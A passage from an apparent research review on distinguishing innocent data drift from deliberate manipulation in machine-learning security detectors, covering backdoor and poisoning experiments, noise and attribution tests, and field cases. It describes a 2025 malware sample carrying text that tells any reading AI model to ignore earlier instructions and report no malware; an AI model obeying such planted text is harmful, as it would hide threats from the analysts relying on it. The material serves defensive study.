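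Data cleaning makes manipulation even harder to identify in these studies. Haque and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both label an app malicious if at least four scanners flag it and benign if none do, which excludes apps with one to three detections. Malware tuned to evade scanners is more likely than other malware to fall in the excluded range, or to get no detections and be labeled benign. Haque and colleagues also left out apps that their tools could not unpack, although they cite SoumniBot, a trojan that obfuscates its manifest (the file in which an app declares its components) to hinder analysis. They also kept only features with enough variation, which cut the number of features from 9.69 million to 4,561 and removed any found in fewer than about one app in a thousand. This filter would remove traces of a trick that a single group used in a few hundred apps.

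Kalný and colleagues removed about 10% of the files in the Windows data because the internal timestamps did not fit the dates the files were first submitted. Forged timestamps are one possible reason for the mismatch. The *FARM* experiments excluded packed files, whose contents are compressed or encrypted, because packing complicates drift. Both rules are sensible for studying drift, but they tend to remove files whose authors had something to hide.

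Fan and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts on a file settle after about a year, so rescanning after that will correct many early mistakes. It will not correct the verdict on a file that no scanner ever learned to recognise.

These studies are also limited by their use of reconstructed detectors. Chow and colleagues built their base model years after the apps appeared, so no malware author can have responded to it, however much manipulation the archive contains. The same is true of the models that Haque and colleagues tested. Only the records of a deployed detector could show such a response, and they would have to include each version of the model, the dates it was in use, and the files normally left out of research datasets.

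## Experiments that include both drift and manipulation

An archive of malware does not record which files someone altered to fool a detector. In a laboratory, researchers can alter some samples themselves, include others that are merely new, and check whether a method tells the two groups apart. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tested this distinction directly. By their account, earlier work had tried either to detect drift or to stop attacks.

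Yudin and colleagues are concerned that an attacker's samples can enter the training set as if they were new software, because operators retrain on samples that a drift detector has flagged as unfamiliar. They assume the worst case, in which this has already happened and the model contains a backdoor. The attacker has added a hidden pattern to some benign training samples and left their labels correct, so the model now treats the pattern as a sign of harmless software.

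### How the noise test works

A model classifies a backdoored malicious sample as benign because the sample contains a hidden pattern, so random changes that damage the pattern should let the malicious features dominate again and flip the verdict. A drifting sample has no such pattern, and Yudin and colleagues expect it to lie farther from the decision boundary than a backdoored one, even when the model has misclassified it. They therefore expect the same noise to change its score less, but still more than a familiar sample's score, because the model has less basis for its verdict on an unfamiliar sample.

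The test measures these changes in four steps.

1. The operator chooses a list of noise sizes, starting at 0. The size is the number of features whose values the test replaces.
2. For each size M, the test makes N noisy copies of the sample. It replaces the features that SHAP ranks as most important, taking the new values from a randomly chosen training sample.
3. It runs the copies through the model and averages their malware logits, z̄(M). The logit is the model's raw score for the malware class, before conversion into a probability.
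4. It computes the percentage change from the noise-free score, C(M) = |z̄(M) − z̄(0)| / |z̄(0)| × 100.

A sample whose change exceeds a threshold counts as backdoored. For example, a malicious sample with the hidden pattern might start with a logit of −4 and rise to +5 under noise, a change of 225%, while a familiar malicious sample might fall from 6 to 4.5, a change of 25%.

The formula divides by the starting score, so a small change in a score near zero can be a large percentage change. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 is a 200% change, while a rise from 4 to 8 is only a 100% change.

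If the noise is too small, the pattern survives and the backdoored sample looks stable, but if it is too large, every sample changes a lot.

### The two settings

| | Network traffic | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Data | USTC-TFC2016, eight classes of traffic | AndroZoo, 152,188 apps from January 2015 to October 2016 |
| Samples standing in for drift | One class left out of training (Gmail, Skype, Shifu or Tinba) | Malware families with about ten samples or fewer, or with only one |
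| Poisoning rate | 5% of benign training samples | 2% |
| Poisoned models tested | 8 | 4 |
| Accuracy on ordinary test data | 97.2–99.5% | 98.38–99.99% |
| Attack success rate | 77.4–86.1% | 59.31–73.25% |
| Largest noise size | 200 features | 400 features |
| Noisy copies per size | 100 | 10,000 |

The traffic came from four benign applications (Gmail, Facetime, Skype and FTP) and four botnets (HTBot, Shifu, Tinba and Geodo). The detector was an image classifier that read the bytes of each session as a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image. Yudin and colleagues tried three variants of the attack with each of the four left-out classes, and kept the eight models on which the attack worked more than 75% of the time. The results therefore don't cover weaker backdoors in this setting. The models classified most of the left-out samples correctly, so the drift did little harm.

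With Gmail left out and a noise size of 100, the malware logit changed on average by about 225% for backdoored samples, about 150% for Gmail samples, and 25% to 75% for the familiar classes. Yudin and colleagues had predicted this order. The averages came from 50 samples per group, and the gap between backdoored samples and the rest remained statistically significant at larger noise sizes.

This order did not hold when they left out Tinba. Backdoored samples still changed most at noise sizes above 100, but Tinba samples changed no more than familiar ones, and the separation was also unclear for several other left-out classes. Yudin and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how distinct the left-out class is, because Gmail samples form one tight cluster in a plot of the data, while Tinba samples are scattered among the other classes. The choice of noise may also have contributed, since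 the replacement values in this setting came from malware and should disturb benign Gmail sessions more than Tinba traffic, which is already malicious.

To choose a threshold, the team plotted the detection rate minus the highest false-alarm rate on any clean class. The best thresholds were between 140% and 160%, a range that includes the average change for Gmail. A threshold of 150% would therefore flag roughly half of the Gmail sessions if their values spread evenly around the average. A score of 0.6 on the plotted measure could mean 90% detection with 30% false alarms, or 60% detection with no false alarms.

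For the Android test, Yudin and colleagues used the 10,000 most important Drebin features and a small neural network. The network did no better than guessing on the rare families, so here the drift was harmful. Under noise, percentage change rose most steeply for backdoored apps, second most steeply for drifting apps, and much less for familiar apps. The team reported no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate for Android. The curves show that both kinds of unusual app differ from familiar ones, but not how reliably the method can tell backdoored apps from drifting ones.

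Neither setting included change over time. A rare family from 2015 is unfamiliar to the model, but its developers used the same Android versions and libraries as the developers of the training apps. The labels were also cleaner than an operator's would be, because Yudin and colleagues left out apps that only a few scanners flag. Haque and colleagues and Fan and colleagues did the same.

### Detectors built for one of the two causes

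Yudin and colleagues also ran DUBIOUS, a detector that Yudin and Izmailov designed in 2023 to detect only poisoned samples. It also adds noise of different sizes, then compares the model's responses with stored responses to clean samples. On the network traffic it caught 96% of poisoned samples but made errors on 32% of all samples, mostly by calling benign traffic poisoned. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples, it must have flagged about 60% of the clean ones. On left-out Gmail samples its error rate rose to 72%, split about evenly between clean and poisoned samples, which made it unusable on new traffic.

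Yudin and colleagues give no error rates in their comparison with CADE, which flags samples far from every known class. They trained CADE on the Android data and plotted the compressed samples. Drifting and poisoned apps were spread through the whole space, and many small families formed no cluster, so no distance threshold could have separated drifting apps from poisoned ones. This test is harder than CADE's original one, where each Android family had at least 100 samples. It also requires CADE to identify why a sample is far away, which CADE is not claimed to do.

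These comparisons support the argument that a tool for one cause can fail when the other is present. They don't show how much the noise test improves on either tool, because Yudin and colleagues never report the noise test's error rate in the same form. They describe their results as preliminary in the abstract but conclude that the method correctly identified poisoned and drifting samples in the network setting, a claim that the Tinba result does not fit.

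### What the noise test takes for granted

The test can only work on a model that has already learned the hidden pattern, because until then damaging the pattern does not change the verdict. An attacker's first poisoned files would therefore probably look like any other new benign files, and the test would not keep them out of the training set. It could later recognise the malicious files that exploit the pattern.

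The operator also has to choose where the noise comes from. Yudin and colleagues used values from malware in the network setting and values from benign apps in the Android setting, because all the drifting apps there were malicious. Someone running a live detector doesn't know whether a strange file is malicious, so they would have to try both kinds of noise and would need a rule for combining the results. The researchers found the best noise size and threshold using data in which they knew which samples were backdoored. An operator could set a false-alarm limit on clean files but would have no known backdoored samples to tune against.

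Files with identical feature vectors also respond identically when a feature is replaced. Suppose the operator of the three-feature detector replaces the most influential feature of each file with the value from an SMS stealer in the reference data. For the new file, this removes the payment library and raises the score from −0.5 to +2.5, a change of 600%. For an ordinary shopping app, the score rises from −3.0 to 0, a change of 100%. The honest banking app, the repackaged malware and the disguised stealer all change by 600% because they share a vector. The detector contains no backdoor, and ordinary training gave the payment library its large weight. A high percentage therefore shows that a verdict rests on a few features, which can also be true for an honest app.

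Yudin and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the noise test. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) showed that attackers can defeat drift detectors as well as classifiers, though altering files more heavily sometimes made them more conspicuous.

### Attacks on ageing Android detectors

Drift and manipulation can also combine, because an old model may be easier to fool. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines this with KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps dated from 2008 to 2020. The study's static features record the permissions and intents (requests for actions by other app components) that an app declares. Its dynamic features count the system calls the app makes when it runs on an emulator or a real phone.

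The researchers trained seven types of classifier under several schedules. In one, a model learned from a single year and was then tested on apps from later years without updates. In another, it learned from all the years up to a given date. The baseline was a model tested on apps from its own training year. The researchers then altered the feature vectors of test apps within a fixed limit and measured accuracy on the original and altered versions. They treat the natural change between years as drift and their own alterations as the attack, which keeps the two causes separate.

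The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows how far accuracy on altered apps fell below its same-year level, in percentage points.

| Apps and features | Training data | Unaltered apps | Altered apps | Fall from same-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | One year | 80.7 | 49.8 | 10.5 |
| Emulator, static | All earlier years | 82.7 | 56.3 | 3.6 |
| Emulator, dynamic | One year | 74.3 | 72.8 | 18.0 |
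| Emulator, dynamic | All earlier years | 60.5 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| Real phone, static | One year | 86.1 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| Real phone, static | All earlier years | 87.4 | 61.5 | 1.4 |
| Real phone, dynamic | One year | 78.2 | 77.3 | 16.9 |
| Real phone, dynamic | All earlier years | 69.3 | 66.6 | 18.7 |

For models without updates, the drop in the last column grew with the number of years between training and test. The rank correlation was between 0.56 and 0.76 in the four combinations of device and features, and all four were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that robustness to attack declines as a model ages.

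That conclusion needs care because the fall in accuracy on altered apps includes errors the models would have made anyway. With dynamic features, the one-year models' accuracy on altered apps was 17 to 18 percentage points below its same-year level, but the alterations lowered their accuracy by only about one point. Nearly all of the fall must come from ordinary ageing, since the models made almost as many mistakes on the unaltered apps.

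The alterations lowered accuracy by 27 to 31 points with static features. But the attacks did not usually become more effective as the one-year models aged. The median ratio of attack success on later apps to success on same-year apps was 1.015 on the emulator data and 0.999 on the real-phone data. In some cases attacks did more damage over time, mainly to models trained on the earliest years. The researchers describe this as an association that depends on the configuration, and do not claim that drift caused it.

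Retraining on all earlier years helped with static features but lowered accuracy with dynamic ones. With static features, it also raised the share of correct verdicts that an alteration could flip, from 22.2% to 25.6% on the emulator data and from 18.2% to 23.6% on the real-phone data. The published accuracy and attack figures can't all be averages over the same tests, so they are probably medians, and small differences between them mean little.

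These attacks changed lists of numbers and did not produce working apps. The researchers designed them against a simple stand-in model and then tried them on the seven classifiers. One of the two alteration methods had almost no effect because correcting the altered values to legal ones removed most of its changes. The researchers warn against taking this result as a sign that the models are strong.

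These results mean that a rise in missed malware on an old model is poor evidence of an attack, even when one is under way. The researchers suggest that drift may bring new apps closer to the decision boundary, where small changes flip the verdict more easily. This conflicts with the reasoning behind the noise test, in which Yudin and colleagues assume that drifting samples lie farther from the boundary than backdoored ones. Neither team measured the distance. If drift often moves samples towards the boundary, as Tripathi and colleagues also assume in their early-warning test, the noise test would misclassify many drifting samples as backdoored.

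### A control for innocent change

A manipulation detector needs to be tested on data that changed without an attacker's involvement. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test, though on images. Its method aims to detect adversarial images, which attackers have altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Like OWAD, it uses a permutation test, here to decide whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same source as a reference set of clean ones.

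The method combines two statistics, both computed from the classifier's internal features f(x). The first compares how widely the two sets are spread:

VD = (V_P − V_Q)², where V = E[k(f(x), f(x))] − E[k(f(x), f(x′))]

Here k measures the similarity of two images, x and x′ are separate images from the same set, and P and Q are the sources of the reference images and the incoming images. The second statistic adds random noise to each image and compares how the internal features respond in the two sets. Much like the test by Yudin and colleagues, it relies on the idea that manipulated inputs react differently to noise.

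Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test checks for any difference between the two sources, so an innocent change could also trigger it. To measure how often, they used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They compared an innocent change, CIFAR-10.1, which is a newer collection of photographs in the same categories, with a standard attack on CIFAR-10 images. Each test compared 100 reference images with 50 incoming ones. They report results for each statistic alone.

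| Statistic | False alarms on the innocent change | Attack batches detected | Attack batches detected when false alarms are limited to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Response to noise | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |

Both statistics separated attacked batches from innocently changed ones almost perfectly. The last column uses an alarm threshold chosen on the innocently changed data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a test should raise an alarm only when the change exceeds an acceptable amount.

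That idea carries over to security data, but the numbers are much less likely to. An operator could set the threshold on past changes with confirmed innocent causes, such as the increase in users and the system update at the electricity company that Han and colleagues studied. The innocent change here was mild, since both collections showed the same ten kinds of object. A new banking app or a new protocol may differ from the reference data far more than that. The attacks were also strictly limited in how much they could change each pixel, while a malware author may add whole components. The statistics worked because the attack produced the larger change, and with software the innocent change could easily be larger.

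The combined test also detects fewer attacked batches when only a small share of the images is altered. In a separate experiment with a stronger attack, Zhou and colleagues varied that share. When 10% of a batch was altered, the test detected 65.0% of batches of 50 images and 96.1% of batches of 1,000. When 2% was altered, those rates fell to 5.0% and 11.1%. These are about the same as the false-alarm rates of the single statistics on the innocent change, so an alarm at that level of contamination would be almost no help in telling whether the cause was an attack. Against an attacker who also tried to avoid detection, the combined test caught 44.8% of batches in which every image was altered.

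An alarm also applies to the whole batch. Zhou and colleagues describe a way to rank the images by how much each contributed to the alarm, but they give no guarantee for individual images. An analyst with a flagged week of apps would still need to find the manipulated ones.

### Attacks detected by their attributions

If manipulation changes the reasons for a verdict, a defender might look for unusual attributions instead of unusual inputs. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, built a detector on this idea for networks of connected household and industrial devices. They trained an autoencoder on the SHAP values of unaltered traffic. The detector flags an input as manipulated when the autoencoder reconstructs its SHAP values poorly.

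The tests of the detector used CIC-IoT2023, a public dataset from a laboratory network of 105 devices, and three standard methods of altering inputs. The detector raised 45 false alarms on 10,000 clean samples. Out of 10,000 altered samples per method, it missed 52, 0 and 96. A comparison model trained on altered samples raised 265 false alarms and missed 1,023, 790 and 3,351.

The alterations changed the explanations. The time between packets ranked 33rd of 39 features in importance on clean samples and rose to second or fourth on altered ones, while the top feature stayed the same. The published SHAP values for two of the three alteration methods are identical for every feature, which suggests a copying error, so the exact rankings are doubtful.

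The test data contained no natural drift, because Sharma and colleagues split a single collection from one laboratory into training and test sets, with the same devices and network in both. They set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of reconstruction errors on clean validation data. On more clean data from the same source, this threshold should produce about 1% false alarms whatever the detector has learned about attacks. The observed rate of 0.45% therefore mainly shows that the test data resembled the validation data.

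In use, the detector would encounter devices and software that were absent from the laboratory, and these can produce unfamiliar attributions without any attacker. On a network that carries a million flows a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.45% would mean 4,500 false alarms a day. If a company then installs a new type of camera that accounts for 1% of flows, and the autoencoder reconstructs all of its attributions poorly, the detector would label another 10,000 flows a day as manipulated.

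If attributions on such a network changed as quickly as those for the Android apps that Haque and colleagues followed, a threshold set on one month's attributions might be out of date by the next month.

The experiment also doesn't show that manipulation was easier to find from the attributions than from the inputs. Sharma and colleagues did not report the comparison needed to test this, a second autoencoder trained on the raw features of the same clean samples. They also describe no step that restored valid values after alteration, so some altered flows may have combined values that no real connection could have. The detector may have learned to recognise impossible traffic, which a simple rule could also do.

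El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect of such rules by altering flows from public benchmarks and then repairing any that broke network protocol rules, for example by having a TCP flag without using TCP. At medium attack strength, the repair reduced the success of one method from 63.7% to 51.5% and of another from 74.6% to 58.8%, so part of the attacks' apparent strength came from flows that could not exist.

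El-Mahmoud and colleagues mainly studied the explanations themselves, which depended heavily on how the team computed them, even for the same model and traffic. LIME, which explains a verdict by fitting a simple model to random variations of the input, gave the same top features on every repetition in 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the team restricted the variations to valid traffic, the average overlap between repetitions in those six cases fell to 0.575. For a neural network on one dataset, the LIME and SHAP rankings had a correlation of −0.137, so they tended slightly towards opposite orders.

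Changing the explanation software could therefore set off a detector like Sharma and colleagues', even without an attack or drift. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not compare different periods of traffic, so their audit doesn't show how much natural change would add. Sharma and colleagues mention an earlier framework for 6G mobile networks that uses explanations to guide retraining when traffic drifts. They report that its designers tested it only on conventional attacks, not on inputs altered to fool the model. That framework and Sharma and colleagues' detector each cover either drift or manipulation, and neither evaluation shows what would happen if new devices and an attacker arrived in the same week.

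## Reports of manipulation and drift in deployed systems

Researchers who alter their own samples know the cause of every anomaly in advance, but the staff who run a detector have to infer the cause from whatever records they have. Some companies have published accounts of such cases, with widely varying amounts of evidence.

### A surge in one ransomware family

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case in which analysts at the security company McAfee noticed an unusually high number of reports of one ransomware family (ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment). People had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time.

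An outbreak was the natural explanation for the samples, but a fault that repeatedly submitted the same file was also possible. The analysts tested both explanations by comparing the samples. All of them had equivalent text strings and the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Repeated copies of one file would have had identical code, and successive versions of a program that criminals were still developing would normally have had different compile times. The analysts found that someone had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce variants of one original file.

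Some of the variants did not run, although they still counted as members of the family. This also makes an outbreak less likely, since ransomware that doesn't run earns nothing. MITRE lists the case as poisoning because companies and researchers train detectors on VirusTotal's data, but it identifies no culprit and no model that learned from the files. A researcher testing how scanners handle rewritten code could have left the same traces. The evidence shows that the surge was artificial, but not that anyone meant to corrupt a detector.

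A drift monitor would probably have treated the surge as ordinary change, because each file looked like a normal member of a known family and only the family's share of the week's files was unusual. An operator who retrained in response would have added the planted files to the training data, as in the concept-based poisoning that Korycki and Krawczyk simulated.

### Spam that users reported as legitimate

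Gmail's spam filter learns partly from its users, who can mark wrongly filtered messages as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of their own messages as not spam. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

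A rise in such reports can also have an innocent cause. If a filter update starts sending a popular newsletter to the spam folder, many honest users will report it as not spam in the same week. Bursztein doesn't explain how Google ruled this out or say whether any of the four attempts changed the filter.

He advises other operators to make sure that a small group of users or network addresses cannot supply a large share of the training data. An operator who tracks those shares would also see whether a surge came from a few hundred busy accounts or from many ordinary ones. He also recommends running the newly trained model beside the old one on the same traffic, and testing it on a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages before release. These two checks can show that an update has done damage, but a model trained on badly chosen data would fail them without any attack, as in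 the updates that Fan and colleagues spoiled on purpose.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. They tested one early filter in a laboratory, and Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so the figure may not apply to Gmail.

Proving that reports are false doesn't show who sent them. Bursztein describes attackers who gave fake approval to other people's legitimate content to hide their own activity or to get Google to punish the owner.

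### Phishing pages with altered logos

Phishing pages imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked a security company for data from its deployed deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 samples scored so close to the decision boundary that the company sent them to experts for manual review.

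The team analysed the phishing pages among these samples to find out why the detector had struggled. The vast majority were "out of distribution", meaning they differed from every sample in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, the team found evasion techniques known for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 pages labelled "evasive".

According to MITRE's record of the case, which credits Norton's research group, the attackers' main tactic was to alter brand logos by hand in simple ways. The detector combined several image classifiers, each of which checked for one sign of phishing, such as a password form or a resemblance to a known brand. The altered logos fooled the classifier that compared pages with known brands, but the other classifiers still flagged the pages, so the attackers did not evade the whole system.

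An altered logo can be innocent, since companies redesign their logos and web designers crop them. That is unlikely here, because a page that shows a distorted version of a company's logo, asks for the customer's password and does not belong to the company has no obvious honest purpose. It is less certain that the attackers changed the logo to fool a model. MITRE writes only that the pages "appeared" to use such strategies, and a careless phisher might also produce a poor copy.

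These results come closest to measuring the ratio of drift to manipulation in a deployed detector, but they have two limits. Reviewers would never have seen a page that fooled the detector completely, because it would have received a confident benign verdict. The "out of distribution" group could also include pages that someone had altered heavily, because the label describes a page's distance from the training data.

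### Malware that addressed an AI model

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found malware that a user in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal. It contained plain English text telling any AI model that read it to ignore its earlier instructions and report finding no malware. The text appeared to target the language models that analysts use to examine suspicious files. MITRE reports that the text did not work on the models Check Point tested.

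Most manipulation leaves no record of the author's reason in the file, but this file contained a passage that had no function in the program and made sense only as a message to a model. Any innocent explanation would have to concern the author's wider purpose. The malware seemed unfinished, and it printed the files it collected to the screen instead of sending them to anyone. It may have been a criminal's prototype or an experiment. MITRE lists the author as an unknown threat actor.

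Bursztein gives an older example of the same kind of evidence. A spammer added a section to his emails that Gmail did not display and filled it with the names of reputable websites. The only plausible purpose of this hidden text was to influence the filter. This is stronger evidence of evasion than an unused payment library in an SMS stealer, because few honest senders hide lists of reputable websites in their messages.

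### Anomalies with other causes

In late 2017, the price of bitcoin rose past $10,000, and Google's anomaly detector for rented cloud computers began to find machines whose resource use had changed drastically. A customer starting a large new computing job might cause a similar change. According to Bursztein, the cause was cryptocurrency mining by people who had obtained the machines through stolen credit cards, hijacked accounts or misuse of Google's free offer. Mining on Google's cloud doesn't normally pay for itself, which is a reason to doubt that honest customers were doing it. Google warned customers whose machines had been compromised.

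The activity was abusive, but Bursztein doesn't suggest that the miners were trying to fool the detector. They wanted free computing power, and their machines stood out because mining uses resources unusually. In the terms used for malware, this was closer to new-class drift than to evasion, and the right response was to teach the system to recognize mining.

The best field evidence for an innocent cause comes from an electricity company where Han and colleagues traced a surge in false alarms partly to a system update. An intruder who had altered the device could in principle have produced similar logs. The system's operators were able to say what had changed, which no analysis of the logs alone could have established.

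An experiment in *Trident* shows that legitimate software can look like an attack even when the reason for the verdict is clear. A language model read reports of what programs did when run in isolation and judged one benign program to be malware, partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which control how web traffic is routed. The program had a valid signature and a registered copyright, and no scanner on VirusTotal flagged it.

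The researchers wrote a rule to detect the behaviour the model had flagged as suspicious and ran it on 7,006 benign files. The rule flagged 158 of them (2.3%), so the behaviour was uncommon but not a reliable sign of malware. The model itself wrongly flagged 8.8% of 500 benign programs. The test used archived files, so nobody had to deal with the false alarms, but a company that checked 10,000 similar benign files a day would get about 230 alerts from that rule alone.

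Manipulation can also cause false alarms on benign software. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) showed that adding small, harmless traces of malware to benign Android apps could make antivirus engines label them malicious. Detectors trained on those labels would then learn from planted errors. The researchers demonstrated that the attack is possible but did not document criminals using it. Even so, an analyst who finds that a flagged app is harmless should ask why the scanners disagreed, especially if many similar apps arrive together.

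### What feature attributions could have added

The decisive evidence in these cases mostly came from outside any single sample. The table compares that evidence with what an attribution for one sample could have shown.

| Anomaly | Evidence for the cause | Could one sample's attribution have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surge in a ransomware family | Shared strings and compile time, and signs of a rewriting tool | No, the analysts had to compare many files |
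| Mass "not spam" reports | Google did not publish it | No, the people who report a message are not part of it |
| Uncertain verdicts on phishing pages | Experts saw the altered logos | Partly, since it could show that the brand check contributed little |
| Malware with a message to AI models | The text of the message | Only if the detector recorded that text as a feature |
| Cloud computers with changed usage | Usage typical of mining, and signs of compromised accounts | It could show the change in usage, but not who was responsible |
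| Benign program that changed proxy settings | Signature, clean scans and 158 benign files with the same behaviour | No, it would only have highlighted the suspicious behaviour |
| False alarms at the electricity company | The operators' account of the update | No |

The phishing row shows how an attribution might help an analyst decide what to check. If the brand classifier finds nothing while the others find strong signs of phishing, the analyst has reason to look at the logo. A new phishing design could produce the same disagreement, so someone would still have to look at the page.

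### How often attackers target the model

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to make a model err). MITRE's catalogue has since added the phishing case, but it still contains few attacks on security detectors. Its July 2026 release has 68 case studies, nearly three-quarters of which are exercises that researchers carried out themselves. Only three of the real incidents involved malware or phishing detectors, and MITRE lists the attacker as unknown in all three.

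Although few incidents have been reported, researchers have shown that commercial detectors can be fooled. According to MITRE, researchers found a way in 2019 to make malware evade a detector made by the security company Cylance, and in 2021 Kaspersky's own researchers got most of their altered malware past one of the company's models. Criminals may have done the same without being caught, or they may have had easier ways to reach their victims.

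Bursztein's account suggests that criminals routinely adapt to detectors. He describes underground services that test a file against all antivirus products, and others that disguise malicious documents and offer a warranty that scanners will miss them. Customers of these services are manipulating their files without needing to know anything about a particular model. How often attackers "target the model" therefore depends on the definition. Almost no documented attacks use a model's internal mathematics, but editing a file until scanners stop detecting it is common enough to support a market.

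The effort an attack takes is a plausible reason for the difference. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker will choose the easiest method that works. They examined a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible, without seeing how the detector worked. The first-placed team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. A few hundred attempts would be easy to miss in a large company's daily traffic. Limiting the number of attempts per user helps, but Bursztein notes that it also encourages attackers to use fake accounts and hijacked computers, which would scatter the evidence of probing across many apparent users.

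Real systems also have several layers of defence. Facebook's spam defence, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, mixes machine learning with other methods, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The system doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker can't easily learn which change helped. A deep model in such a system mostly receives what the earlier layers let through, so its unusual explanations may reflect changes in those layers as well as in the attackers' behaviour.

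Academic research has concentrated on a narrower problem, attacks on deep learning. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 78 of those 88 considered only deep learning. Only three papers gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort involved. When asked whether real attackers compute gradients, the calculations behind most laboratory attacks, the team answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

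None of these sources shows how often anomalies in general are caused by manipulation. Companies choose which cases to publish, and they cannot report manipulation they did not notice. MITRE's catalogue covers only attacks, so it leaves out faulty updates that resembled them, and its case studies do not include the attempts on Gmail's filter. Bursztein counts four attempts on that filter but does not say how many other surges in user reports were honest. The only data here for estimating a base rate come from the phishing study, which starts from a known group of uncertain samples but covers one type of attack at one company over one month.

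## Analysts: interviews, surveys and triage procedures

The companies in the field reports usually found the cause of an anomaly in information that the detector never used, such as compile times, user accounts or an operator's memory of an update. Finding this information is normally the job of a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and decides which alarms need a response. Researchers have interviewed these teams about their alarms, asked for their opinions on explanations, and tested them on real cases.

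### What analysts call a false alarm

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of which were in the UK. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false.

Interviewees used "false alarm" in two senses. Sometimes no security event had taken place. More often, in their view, the rule had correctly matched activity that had a legitimate purpose. One interviewee called this a benign trigger. For example, a tool may correctly report outdated versions of Java on machines where a company has decided to keep them. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers, although nobody counted them.

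If a detector flagged a new banking app for reading SMS messages, the alarm would be a benign trigger, because the app does read them and does so for a legitimate purpose. Successful evasion raises no alarm, so this vocabulary has no term for it.

Analysts often found the innocent explanation outside their own tools. One team investigated a surge of ICMP traffic, the messages network devices use to test connections and report errors. The networking staff at the next desks could not explain it. Someone had deployed a new security tool without telling the analysts. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to an unfamiliar company, then learned that the customer had just bought that company. In the survey, 15 of the 20 respondents agreed that keeping up with changing network configurations was difficult but necessary for diagnosing an alert. Changes like these may not be logged,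 so an empty change log is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Senior managers helped recruit the participants, and most of the centres belonged to the security industry, so other teams may work differently. Only two survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so the study is better evidence of how analysts investigate alarms than of how they would read feature attributions.

### What practitioners want from explanations

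Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 practitioners about machine learning between November 2021 and September 2022. Seven were managers, only two were analysts, and the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester. Four members of the research team had also worked on CADE.

The interviewers described four kinds of explanation: the most important features, the model's confidence, similar past examples, and the history of the file or address. Of the 18 participants, 14 to 16 thought each kind would help. Ten wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine to understand the security event itself. Feature attributions can serve both purposes, but participants also asked for context, such as who was attacking and what to do next. They were mostly giving opinions about examples,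 so the interviews don't show whether explanations would improve anyone's decisions.

Few of the practitioners were thinking about manipulation. Four named robustness against attacks as important in choosing a tool. Some believed that evading a machine-learning detector took more expertise than evading a written rule, but the scanner-testing services that Bursztein describes suggest otherwise.

Two participants described reasoning about change. A security engineer said that if a tool suddenly flagged packets it had previously let through, he or she would ask whether the model had been refined and would investigate the earlier packets. A researcher wanted to know what had changed in malicious campaigns and why, instead of simply retraining on the latest data. The researcher's request comes closest to the problem of telling drift from manipulation, but only one participant raised it, and Mink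 and colleagues did not ask the others about it.

Participants also worried about wrong explanations. An analyst who accepts a plausible but wrong reason to call an alarm false may dismiss a real attack.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

In April 2025, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026) gave 12 analysts at one European centre six real cases from the centre's records and 30 minutes to work through them. The analysts had their usual tools and data but could not use AI, which was not part of the centre's normal workflow. For each case, the analysts decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

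| Case | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Developer's ordinary activity | 11 | 1 |
| Infected machine contacting an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets on an unstable WiFi connection | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | 10 | 4 |

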